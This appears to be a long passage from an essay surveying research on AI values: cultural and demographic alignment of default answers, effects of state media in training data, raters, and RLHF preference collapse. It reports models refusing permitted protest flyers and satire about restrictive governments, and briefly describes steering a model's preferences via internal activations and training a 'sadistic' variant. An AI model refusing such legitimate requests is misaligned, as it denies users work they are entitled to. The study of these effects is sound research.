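Even an unstable value should predict more than the answer that revealed it. Researchers could ask an assistant to weigh family duty against a parent's independence in one setting, average the results over different wordings and option orders, and check whether the average predicts the assistant's advice in new conversations. If it does, but a different weighting predicts what the assistant writes in school essays, the assistant has a value that changes with context. If the measured weighting never predicts new advice better than a randomly shuffled one, researchers have no reason to attribute even an unstable value to the assistant.

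Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, ran a test much like this on five leading models. They measured preferences among possible donation recipients by pairwise choices and by asking for a complete ranking, and the two orders correlated at 0.91 to 0.92. When the models advised users in separate conversations on which of two recipients to give to, their choices closely followed the measured preferences, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. That task is similar to the original pairwise question, but the correlations were still 0.80 to 0.91 when models divided $100,000 among 36 recipients. The models also refused more often to give advice when they ranked the recipients low.

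As in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, the preferences had little effect on effort. On a reading test, accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between favoured and disfavoured recipients, and not always in the expected direction. Slama and colleagues suggest that training for helpfulness may suppress such effects when a user needs a task done. The measured preferences were informative about advice, which is what matters to someone asking about a care home.

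Evidence from inside a model could also distinguish the two cases. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal activity of two models as they considered tasks, and found a pattern that predicted which tasks each model would choose. In Gemma-3-27B, strengthening the pattern for one task and weakening it for the other made the model choose the first task about 99% of the time, while the opposite change made it choose that task about 1% of the time. This is hard to reconcile with the artefact account, because something that tracks the model's evaluation of a task also controls its choice.

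The same pattern gave harmful tasks a lower score than benign ones when Gemma acted as the default assistant, and a higher score when a prompt told it to play an evil character. Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of underlying preferences that stayed the same across characters. At least in Gemma, prompted characters seem to share some of the machinery for valuing things but differ in what they value. The pattern did not carry over between the default assistant and a version of the larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B, that the researchers had trained to be sadistic, so the sharing may be limited to smaller models or to prompted characters.

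## Which people an assistant's default answers resemble

Even if an assistant's values belong only to the character it plays by default, we can ask whose answers that character's resemble. Researchers usually start from a survey that thousands of people have already taken. They ask a model the same questions without describing any user, and repeat each question because the replies vary. Then they measure how closely the replies match those of people in different countries, religions and income groups.

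In most of these comparisons since 2023, default answers have come closest to those of educated, well-off and less religious people in rich Western countries. How close they come depends on the model and the questions.

### Scoring agreement

Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, score a person's agreement with a model on each question as

agreement = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of points on the scale

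One question in the European Social Survey describes someone to whom tradition is important. Respondents rate how much that person is like them, from 1 ("very much like me") to 6 ("not like me at all"). If the daughter with the frail father chooses 1 and the model's usual answer is 4, the gap is 3 and their agreement is 1 − 3/6 = 0.50. A neighbour who chooses 3 has a gap of 1 and an agreement of 0.83. Averaging over all the questions gives one score per person, and averaging over people gives a score for a country or social group.

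A perfect match scores 1, but the worst possible mismatch on this question scores 0.17. Two people who answered a five-point question at random would average 0.68. A raw score therefore means little by itself, and differences between groups are more informative.

### Fifty thousand Europeans

Earlier international studies had compared models with countries. Wightman and colleagues added 15 social variables, including education, income, occupation and religion. Their human answers came from interviews in 2023 and 2024 with 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. The 47 questions covered trust, climate change, gay rights and gender equality, along with 21 short descriptions of people, like the one about tradition.

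They asked ten commercial models each question 20 times and took each model's most common answer, leaving out eight questions that at least one model refused every time. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral, and included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

Average agreement ranged from 0.581 to 0.745, depending on the model. The pattern across groups was similar for most models. Agreement rose with education and income and was lower among religious people than among the non-religious. Muslim respondents had the lowest scores of any social group, 0.035 below the average for all respondents. However, people on farms and in the countryside agreed with the models more than people in big cities did.

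Scores differed more between countries than between the groups within any one social variable. Scandinavian and central European countries scored highest and some Balkan and Baltic countries lowest, with Sweden 0.0896 above Bulgaria. Country alone explained from 7.3% (Mistral Large) to 27.8% (Claude Opus 4.6) of the variation in people's scores. For every model, that was about as much as, or more than, all 15 social variables explained together.

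Sweden scores higher than Bulgaria, and differences in social mix, such as more Swedes having degrees and comfortable incomes, can't account for most of the gap. Wightman and colleagues reweighted respondents so that every country had roughly the same social mix as the whole sample, and the differences between countries hardly shrank. For GPT-5.5, the standard deviation of the country averages fell from 0.0249 to 0.0241. The reweighting left some imbalance in religion, which is one of the strongest dividing lines in the data, so social mix may matter slightly more than these figures suggest.

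The results also depend on which questions are asked. On the 21 descriptions of people, which measure abstract values, country explained much less of the variation for the GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral Medium models than on the full set of questions. Wightman and colleagues suggest that answers to broader questions may reflect a country's political climate and media. They also note that several questions concern gender equality and gay rights, and that most models either refuse to answer these or support equal rights. A respondent with traditional views on those subjects will score lower even if she and the model agree about honesty or helping others.

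### How large the gaps are

The differences are small on a scale from 0 to 1. One way to judge their size is to calculate how many steps they would equal if every question had six possible answers.

| Comparison | Difference in agreement | Steps on a six-point question |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden and Bulgaria | 0.0896 | 0.54 |
| Protestants and Muslims | 0.051 | 0.31 |
| People most and least comfortable on their household income | 0.0385 | 0.23 |
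| Women and men | 0.0095 | 0.06 |

On average, a Swede's answer is about half a step closer to the model's than a Bulgarian's is. This gap could come from small differences on every question or large differences on a few. If it comes from a few, a user who asks about one of them would notice.

Choosing middle answers can also raise a model's score. If people's answers to a five-point question were spread evenly, a model that always chose 3 would score 0.76 with them, while one that always chose 1 would score 0.60. The formula penalises firm answers, which probably helps explain why six of the ten models scored below the 0.68 that random answers would produce. It also favours groups whose members avoid the ends of the scale, at least when the model does so too. Wightman and colleagues name Mistral Large as leaning towards the middle, along with Claude Opus 4.7 in the main text and Opus 4.6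 in the appendix. They tested a hypothetical model that always chose the midpoint and found that its pattern of agreement could not explain the main results, though it might account for part of the gap for some groups.

The researchers also prompted the models only in English, whereas the respondents answered in their own languages. Other work suggests that the prompt's language could affect the answers. In *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, Han and Liu put 260 questions from the World Values Survey to four models in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese, and found that answers clustered more by language than by model. *Clash of Languages* (2026) covers 16 languages and reports that models' political neutrality shifts with the language of the prompt.

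Prompting a model in another language can change its answers without bringing them closer to those of the people who speak that language. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) reports that when an Anthropic model was asked questions in Russian, its answers remained closer to those of Americans, Canadians and some Europeans than to those of Russians. Prompting in Bulgarian might therefore change Bulgaria's score without closing the gap, and only a test in Bulgarian could show whether it does.

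### The first comparisons

The European results extend a pattern that researchers first measured in much older models. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) compared nine models with 60 groups of Americans on 1,498 questions from Pew Research polls, a set they called OpinionQA. They compared the probability a model gave to each option with the share of people who chose it. All 60 groups were closer to the American public as a whole than any model was. On most topics, the models agreed with the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change.

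The answers of models with only pretraining were closest to those of moderates and people on lower incomes. OpenAI's feedback-trained models were closer to people who were liberal, educated and well paid, which suggests that post-training had changed whose answers the models resembled. The gaps between groups were modest in these models too. The most recent of them, text-davinci-003, had a similarity score of 0.721 with liberals and 0.661 with very conservative people, and its scores for the richest and poorest groups were only 0.016 apart. All nine models matched people over 65, widowed people and Mormons poorly.

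The same model also caricatured liberals, giving answers that resembled their most common opinion but lacked the disagreement among them. It usually put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, and it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, which no real group of Democrats would do. On religion, though, its answers were closest to those of conservatives.

Durmus and colleagues extended the method to other countries with GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions from Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey. By default, the Anthropic model's answers were most like those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. But its answers could still differ greatly from those of people in the closest country. For example, Americans were far closer to Turks than to the model on whether a good democracy or a strong economy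 was more important. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans, 48.67% of Turks and 83.08% of Russians chose it.

Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Which Humans?*, treated OpenAI's GPT as another country in the World Values Survey. They collected 1,000 GPT answers to each question and compared them with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 nations. GPT's answers were closest to those from the United States and Uruguay, and furthest from those from countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. Across the 49 nations with a measure of cultural distance from the United States, similarity to GPT fell as that distance grew, with a correlation of −0.70.

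GPT's resemblance to Westerners extends beyond political and moral opinions to how it groups words. In one task, people see three words, such as "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", and choose the two that belong together. Hair and beard belong to the same category, while shampoo is used on hair. Westerners tend to pair words by category, and GPT's answers to 20 such sets were most like those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

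In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) placed five versions of GPT, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, on a map of 107 countries and territories. The map uses ten survey questions to plot values on two axes. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, such as tolerance and personal freedom. GPT-4o's distance on the map was 0.20 from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. All five versions leaned towards self-expression, but their positions on the traditional-secular axis varied with no trend over time. The researchers had told the models to answer as "an average human being", so the results reflect the models' picture of an average person as well as their default answers.

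A distance of 0.20 from Finland is compatible with the study of 106 models, which found that most models were further from every country than any two countries were from each other. Points that are close together on a two-dimensional map can be far apart on a dimension the map leaves out. In Atari and colleagues' data, GPT fell near Western countries on the two dimensions that captured the most variation, but it was an outlier among all human populations on the third and fourth. The comparisons show which people a model is nearest to, but it may still be unlike them.

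### Newer models

In June 2026, *The Economist* published a survey of 25 frontier models, using the World Values Survey questions that best separate people by how secular they are and how inclined to self-expression. Most of the models were more secular and more inclined to self-expression than most countries, according to excerpts and charts in the blog post *More biases of AI models* (Why Evolution Is True, 2026). The exception was xAI's Grok, which was high on self-expression but more traditional than nearly every country. The magazine also gave the models questions from a regular poll of American voters, and their answers were much closer to those of 2020 Biden voters than to those of Trump voters.

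The models differed a great deal, and knowing which company made a model did not help much in predicting its position. Tunguz (2026) notes in *AI Worldviews* that GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 were almost in the same place on the magazine's map, while DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V4 Flash were at opposite ends of the secular axis. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) compared ten Chinese and ten American models with people in both countries, and likewise found that American values persisted in the Chinese models.

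When asked whether people who become very rich usually deserve their success, Grok mostly agreed and ChatGPT partly agreed. Claude partly disagreed, citing connections, inheritance and luck, and DeepSeek disagreed outright. A user with traditional views on wealth could therefore find an assistant that shared them. On whether schools should teach children that gender identity can differ from biological sex, ChatGPT generally agreed, Grok objected, and Claude set out the arguments without taking a side. All the assistants supported same-sex marriage, so a user with traditional views on marriage would find none that agreed with her.

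The lean towards Western countries and self-expression has lasted. Atari told MacAndrew (2026), in *AI may sound human...but whose values does it reflect?*, that his team had repeated its analysis with newer models and with questions in Spanish and got nearly the same results. Wightman and colleagues still found the link with education and income in Europe, with models several generations newer than those Santurkar and colleagues had tested.

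Other early findings have held up less well. The secular lean varied between versions of GPT, and it now varies even more, both between companies and between models from the same company. In 2023 every model matched older people poorly, but in the European data the match depends on the model. Some newer models also vary their answers more than text-davinci-003 did. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same reply all 20 times on 76.9% of the European questions, but DeepSeek V4 did so on only 15.1%.

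### Agreement with a group and help for its members

Suppose half of a community answers 1 to a five-point question about duty to parents, and the other half answers 5. A model that answers 3 matches the community's average exactly but is two points away from every member. Comparisons with national averages, such as those by Tao and colleagues, would miss this mismatch. Santurkar and colleagues would catch it because they compare the whole spread of answers. But a model that answered 1 half the time and 5 half the time would match the spread perfectly and still give half the people who asked it the opposite of their own view.

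Wightman and colleagues avoid part of the problem by scoring each person before averaging. Their results also show how little we can infer about one person from a group label. Even with a person's country and all 15 social variables, they could explain at most 42.8% of the variation in how much people agreed with a model. The rest is variation between people whom the survey would describe in the same way. If we learned that the daughter is a Muslim from Bulgaria, we would lower our estimate of how well the default suits her, but we would still be very unsure.

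An overall score can also leave out the one question that matters to her, since none of the European questions is about caring for an ageing parent. She might score high because she agrees with an assistant about climate change, trust in strangers and equal pay, yet reject everything it tells her about her father. Someone with a low score might find the same advice sensible.

A model's survey answers are also only indirect evidence of the advice it gives. Santurkar and colleagues left open whether the lean they measured would appear in conversation, and Tao and colleagues warn against assuming that a model's survey answers predict its everyday behaviour, even though people's answers predict some of their own behaviour. In the donation experiments described earlier, the preferences researchers measured did carry over to advice. But those experiments compared a model's choices with its own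 advice, and did not test whether some groups received less suitable advice than others.

High agreement is not always desirable. Santurkar and colleagues give the example of a group with racist views, which a developer would not want a model to match. When agreement is low, an assistant can still help a user who says what she wants, as the daughter did when she asked for a rota of night shifts. Low agreement matters most for users who don't know they need to do this. If the European scores carry over to advice, a poor Muslim in Bulgaria is somewhat more likely than a well-off Protestant in Sweden to have to explain her values to get advice that suits her.

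## How training data, raters and company rules shape the default

An assistant's lean towards the values of well-off, secular Westerners could have entered at any stage of its training, from the choice of pretraining text to the later example answers, ratings and company rules.

### Whose text a model learns from

A community influences a pretrained model only through what its members write and what other people write about them. If the daughter's relatives discuss their duties to the old in kitchens and on the phone, they leave no text for developers to collect. Developers also filter the text they collect. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Gururangan and colleagues, who found that automated quality filters disproportionately reject writing in non-standard varieties of a language.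 A model may still learn what outsiders think of the people who write that way. Many of the models Oldenhof and colleagues tested associated Straattaal, a Dutch street language, with migrants, much as Dutch people did.

Governments can publish large amounts of free text in consistent wording. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced such text from the web into models' answers, with China as their main case. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected, roughly 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions, the matching share ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%. Only 12% of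 the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still collect most of the copies.

Companies don't disclose the training data for their commercial models, so Waight and colleagues tested what the models had memorized. They supplied the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state media, and the models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases correctly. Those phrases were probably in the training data.

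The researchers tested whether such text changes answers by giving a small open model, Llama 2 13B, extra pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents: news scripted by the state, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or ordinary web text. They then gave every version standard post-training in English. After only 6,400 scripted articles, almost 80% of the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's. The other two sets had weaker effects in the same direction. After 64,000 documents, the version trained on scripted news answered that China was not an autocracy, while the version trained on web text answered that it was.

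Commercial models show the pattern this experiment would predict. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English, translated the answers into one language and removed the labels. Nine research assistants judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time, compared with about 50% for questions that had nothing to do with China. For example, ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports that ChatGPT said in English that China is not generally considered a democracy, and in Chinese that it depends on how you define "democracy". Larger models showed the difference more often. When a language model judged the answers, it rated the Chinese one more favourable 72.6% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. These percentages measure how often the Chinese answer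 was more favourable, but not by how much.

Chinese writing might well be more favourable to China without any direction from the state, but scripted news had a stronger effect than other news on the same events, which suggests that state direction has an effect of its own. Waight and colleagues also looked at 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of a language's speakers. Where the press was less free, models tended to be more favourable to the government in the local language than in English. This is only a correlation, and they base their argument on all the studies together. They found no evidence that governments had set out to influence chatbots.

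### Reluctance to criticise restrictive governments

Models also treat governments differently from one another even when every question is in English. In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models. Working from an Australian internet address, the Board asked for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. The models refused 14% of requests about Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. They refused 34% of requests about Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, which actively enforce laws against some political criticism.

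Some of this caution may be for the user's sake. The flyer request mentioned a protest in the country concerned, and someone who hands out a flyer against the king in Thailand could go to prison. When models advised against protesting in restrictive countries, they often cited legal and physical danger. That explanation fits the limericks less well, since that request mentioned no protest and gave no sign that the user lived in the country.

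The Board could not determine the cause, and the models' own explanations were little help. Some models cited a general policy against criticising named leaders when asked about Xi Jinping or Mohammed bin Salman, then wrote the flyer about Donald Trump or King Charles. One plausible explanation is that the refusal depends on both pretraining and post-training. A model learns from pretraining text that insulting the Thai king is a crime, and in post-training it learns to decline requests that look dangerous or illegal.

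### From text predictor to assistant

Researchers can separate the two stages by comparing a pretrained model with the assistant its developer made from it. Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, made this comparison with questions that don't name a place, such as "What values shape family life in region/place?" The prompt told the model to be brief and choose the place itself. They first asked eight commercial and open assistants 1,320 of these questions in each of 24 languages.

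The assistants mostly chose places where the language of the question is official, with the share of such references ranging from 43% for Command-R to 78% for GPT-4o mini. Among other countries, five assistants named Japan most often, two named the United States most often, and Gemini named both equally often. The number of different places the assistants named in a language closely tracked that language's share of Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages (rank correlation 0.843). Someone who asks in Assamese therefore tends to get examples from a much narrower set of places than someone who asks in English.

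The researchers then compared eight pretrained models with their post-trained versions, in English only. They used normalised entropy to measure how evenly each model spread its references across countries, where 0 means every reference is to one country and 1 means the references are spread equally. Entropy fell in seven of the eight pairs. For Llama 3.1 70B, it fell from 0.79 to 0.65. The post-trained version named more places (174, up from 117) but referred more often to a few of them, mainly the United States and Japan.

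Researchers can make a finer comparison with the OLMo models because their developer publishes versions from intermediate stages of training. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, typically comes before training on ratings.

| Model | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | Final assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
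| Olmo-3-7B | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

Most of the narrowing came from training on example answers, and later training reversed at most part of it. The prompts may have contributed, because the pretrained models had to complete a sentence while the assistants answered a question. This could inflate the first drop in each row, but it can't explain a difference between two assistants.

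An assistant can also favor Japanese examples without holding Japanese values. It could illustrate family life with a household in Osaka and still advise the daughter to put her own health first. This is probably why the Japanese result is compatible with survey answers that resemble those of Westerners.

In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) measured beliefs more directly. They gave Llama 3.1 70B, before and after post-training, a psychological questionnaire about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive (having intentions), and compared its scores with those of 5,171 adults. Before post-training, the model's scores for good, safe and alive were typical of people, but its score for enticing was slightly too low. After post-training, its score for enticing was about the same, but the other three were significantly lower and fell below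 the human range.

The human range in this comparison appears to be one standard deviation either side of the average, so perhaps one person in six would fall below it too. A pretrained model that answered almost at random would also score near the middle of the scale, so it could look human by chance. Still, the result agrees with an earlier finding by Santurkar and colleagues that feedback training moved OpenAI's models away from the views of moderates and people on lower incomes. Post-training needn't make a model bleak, however. The assistant Claude Opus 5, which Lopez-Sola and colleagues also tested, scored close to the human average on good, safe and enticing.

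### The developer's country

*Made-in China, Thinking in America* compared 20 models with Chinese and American people on 36 questions about moral concerns, such as loyalty and purity, and 19 from the World Values Survey about whether acts such as divorce and euthanasia can be justified. All 20, including the Chinese models, were closer to Americans on both sets, although Chinese models should resemble Chinese people if developers mainly pass on the values around them. On the World Values Survey questions, the models scored about 0.30 higher for similarity to Americans than for similarity to Chinese people, on a scale from −1 to 1. This gap was only 0.03 narrower in the Chinese models. Asking in a group's own language raised similarity to that group by about 0.04, as did telling the model that it was a national of that group's country.

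The questionnaire on moral concerns is an imperfect measure, because even the average answers of Chinese participants were slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people. But every model's answers leaned towards the Americans' by considerably more than that average did.

A second study, *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models* (Kan, He and colleagues, 2026), seems to conflict with the first, reporting that Western models put "Autonomy" first while Chinese models favour "Harmony". Both findings can be true, since a Chinese model could value harmony more than an American model does and still be closer to Americans than to Chinese people. The surveys in *Made-in China, Thinking in America* also left out political questions, partly because some had no Chinese answers. Chinese law requires models to embody socialist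 values, and its effect would probably be clearest on those questions. On personal morality, the developer's country seems to matter little. Chinese and American companies draw on much of the same web text and use similar methods, which may be enough to explain the resemblance.

### Raters and their disagreements

The people who rate answers could also bring their own values into a model. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to prompts about gender. Each person judged five answers on toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. People who rated the same answer disagreed about 85% of the time. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and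 Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did.

Ali and colleagues then trained seven small models separately on ratings from different groups. Models trained on women's ratings gave less toxic answers than those trained on men's, by 0.035 on the study's scale. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'.

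The experiment shows that raters' backgrounds affect the trained model. It doesn't show that some groups are better teachers of emotional awareness, because the trained models were scored by GPT-4o mini, whose standard for emotional awareness may be closer to that of liberal or White raters. Its scores matched those of human experts 85% of the time. The effect of raters' backgrounds could be larger if the raters came from communities that differ more than Americans and Germans on a paid survey site do.

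How the researchers handled disagreement among raters made a bigger difference. They trained models on the same toxicity ratings in five ways and compared each model with one that had no such training.

| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Take the majority's rating | −0.158 |
| Take one person's rating | −0.146 |
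| Keep only answers on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53% more than majority voting did. Having more data, about three ratings per answer, may explain part of the advantage. It can't explain all of it, because averaging did almost as well even though, like majority voting, it leaves only one rating per answer. If two raters find an answer harmless and a third finds it very toxic, averaging keeps some of the third rater's objection, while majority voting discards it. Requiring full agreement did poorly, but that result is less informative because the rule discarded most of the answers.

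Raters may also reduce variety by rewarding what is familiar. The Decoder's *Verbalized Sampling is a simple prompt technique* describes an analysis of 6,874 pairs of answers in which raters consistently preferred the answer to which pretrained models assigned a higher probability. If a reply that begins with the daughter's health sounds familiar to most raters, they may prefer it without thinking about her duties.

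Company rules shape an assistant partly through the people and models that follow them when writing or ranking answers. The effect of a rule is therefore hard to separate from the effect of the raters who apply it, unless a company releases versions of the model trained with and without the rule.

### Between the typical and the ideal

An assistant's default behavior could fall somewhere between how most people act and how they think they should act. People write about both in the text used for training, and raters reward good advice.

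Bear and Knobe write in *Normality* that human judgements of what is normal have this mixed character. In *Caught in the normalisation trap* (Gulf News), they explain that people combine their sense of what is typical with their sense of what is ideal. Their example is the number of hours of television a person watches in a day.

Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Value Biases*, looked for a similar mixture in GPT-4. In separate conversations, they asked for the average amount of something, the ideal amount, and the first number that came to mind. They measured the drift towards the ideal as

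drift = (average − first number) / (average − ideal)

A drift of 0 means the first number equals the average, and a drift of 1 means it equals the ideal. With randomness in its answers turned off, GPT-4 gave 3.5 hours of television as the average, 2 as the ideal and 2.5 as the first number. The drift was (3.5 − 2.5) / (3.5 − 2), or about 0.67. With randomness on, the first number was on the ideal side of the average in 24 of 36 categories, more than chance would predict.

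That count is weaker evidence than it looks. GPT-4's first numbers averaged between 2 and 6 in 32 of the 36 categories, including 3.7 for the calories a person eats in a day. The ideal was below the average in 30 categories, so a tendency to name small numbers would produce many of the same results.

To deal with this problem, Sivaprasad and colleagues invented a hobby called "glubbing" for a second experiment. They gave GPT-4 the weekly glubbing hours of 100 imaginary people. One version of the prompt said that glubbing was healthy and gave the best grades to people with long hours, another did the reverse, and a third gave no grades. GPT-4 reported the average accurately in every version, but when the prompt included grades, its first number shifted towards the hours presented as good. It could therefore identify what was typical and still produce a number closer to the ideal.

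The care-home reply may have a similar origin. A daughter in her position might typically carry on until she collapses, but the assistant describes what a sensible adviser would want her to do. That ideal may not be hers. Sivaprasad and colleagues found no correlation between GPT-4's values and people's in the categories they tested. They attribute GPT-4's implicit ideals to pretraining, but they tested only the finished assistant, so the ideals could also have come from post-training.

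### Weighing the stages

Post-training is more likely than pretraining to have narrowed the default. Fernandez de Landa et al. and Lopez-Sola et al. each compared models before and after post-training, so differences in pretraining text cannot explain the changes they found. In the OLMo models, most of the narrowing came from training on example answers. Ali et al. found that swapping one group of raters for another had less effect than changing how the developer handled raters' disagreements. But nobody has run all of these comparisons on one large, current assistant, and the measures differ too much to show what share of the mismatch each stage causes.

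Pretraining has more influence over what a model can draw on in a given language, and post-training does not erase this influence. In the experiment on Chinese news, the effect of the scripted articles survived English post-training. The language of the question also clearly affected answers about China's leaders but had only a small effect on answers about divorce and euthanasia. This may be because state media cover China's leaders much more heavily.

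A developer could probably change the default answer to the daughter's question more easily by training the model on new example answers than by adding more web pages about filial duty. A large model has almost certainly been trained on text about that duty and can describe it when asked. If she writes in a language with little text online, new examples might help less, because the model would have learned from fewer accounts of families like hers.

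## What happens to minority preferences when feedback is pooled

Suppose 90% of a company's raters prefer a reply that begins with the daughter's health, and 10% prefer one that begins with her duty to her father. The company pools their choices into one reward model and trains the assistant to score highly on it. The assistant might then begin with duty for about one in ten people who ask, or for none. The result depends on how hard the company trains the assistant towards high scores and how often the assistant gave each reply before this training.

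### From votes to rewards

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns paired comparisons into scores. It gives each answer a reward, r, and the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rA − rB))

If two responses have equal rewards, the predicted chance that a rater prefers either one is 50%. Training adjusts the rewards until the predicted percentages fit the raters' choices as closely as possible. A 90% preference requires a reward difference of ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2.

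A 90% preference for A could come from raters who each pick A nine times out of ten, or from two groups, with 90% of raters always picking A and 10% never picking it. The fitted difference is 2.2 in both cases. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of the theory, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out that this approach treats raters as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a shared truth. That suits arithmetic, where the assistant should ignore the 10% of raters who made a mistake, but it suits the daughter's question less well, because the 10% may not be mistaken.

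### Preference collapse

The company next trains the assistant to earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which is usually the version that has learned from example answers. Without the penalty, the assistant could drift into strange text that happens to score well. A number called β sets the size of the penalty. If training reached its exact optimum, the result would be

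probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × e^(reward/β)

With two answers, A and B, the final odds of A to B are the starting odds multiplied by e^(2.2/β), or about 9^(1/β). If the starting model gives both answers equally often, the final odds are about 9^(1/β) to 1.

| β | Odds of A to B | Share of A | Share of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 to 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 81 to 1 | 98.8% | 1.2% |
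| 0.1 | about 3.5 billion to 1 | almost 100% | almost 0% |

The raters' opinions are the same in every row. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls the near-disappearance of the minority's answer "preference collapse". At β = 0.1, this can happen without a large majority. If 70% of raters prefer A, the formula gives A a share of 99.98%.

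Collapse can also come from the starting model, which is Xiao and colleagues' main concern. If the starting model already gives A four times as often as B, then even at β = 1 the odds become 4 × 9, or 36 to 1, and A's share is 97%. If it gives B 99 times as often as A, the assistant will give A only 8% of the time, although 90% of raters prefer it. A perfect reward model would not prevent either result, because the starting odds enter the formula separately from the reward.

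Xiao and colleagues tested how lopsided real starting models are by generating pairs of responses with two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. In most pairs, the starting model gave one response nearly all the probability, while the reward model was much less one-sided. The researchers suspect length is part of the cause, since a text's probability is the product of its pieces' probabilities and so shrinks as the text grows. This makes the experiment hard to apply to opinions, because an assistant could express a view often, in thousands of wordings, even if each wording were very rare.

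The formula also describes the end point of training, but developers often stop earlier. Xiao and colleagues say that stopping early reduces the bias but can't remove it, because the end point is biased. They add that when reward models overfit, as they often do, a β other than 1 may partly correct the rewards. We therefore can't tell from β alone how much of a minority view has survived in a commercial assistant. But the formula offers one explanation for the near-certainty of text-davinci-003's survey answers.

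### A liking for familiar text

Raters' preference for familiar text can strengthen the habits the model already had before feedback training. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) calls this preference typicality bias and notes that it appears even when the alternatives are equally correct.

A small change to the formula shows the effect. Suppose each answer's reward is its merit plus a familiarity bonus of α × ln(starting probability). The trained assistant then gives

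probability of an answer ∝ (starting probability)^(1 + α/β) × e^(merit/β)

Suppose the starting model gives two equally good replies 60% and 40% of the time, and α is 0.5. At β = 0.5 the exponent is 2, and the shares become 69% and 31%. At β = 0.1 the exponent is 6, and the shares become 92% and 8%, even though no rater thinks the first reply is better.

Some evidence suggests that training on raters' choices reduces variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites Liu's finding that training on example answers preserved variety, while later training on preferences reduced it. After the preference training, 40% to 79% of the questions in a test called TruthfulQA each got answers that all meant the same thing. Many of those questions have one right answer, so some of this agreement is welcome.

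The apparent conflict between Liu's finding and the OLMo results, in which most of the narrowing came from example answers, may arise because they concern different kinds of variety. The OLMo results concern the spread of countries across many questions, while Liu measured how much the answers to a single question varied. A model could lose one kind early in post-training and the other later. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that training on examples can leave a model with too little variety or too much, depending on the model and the data.

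A minority answer that has almost vanished from an assistant's replies may still be recoverable. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes Verbalized Sampling, a method that prompts a model for several answers at once, each with a probability, and then picks one at random. The method requires no retraining, but someone has to know to use it.

### Why pooling differs from majority rule

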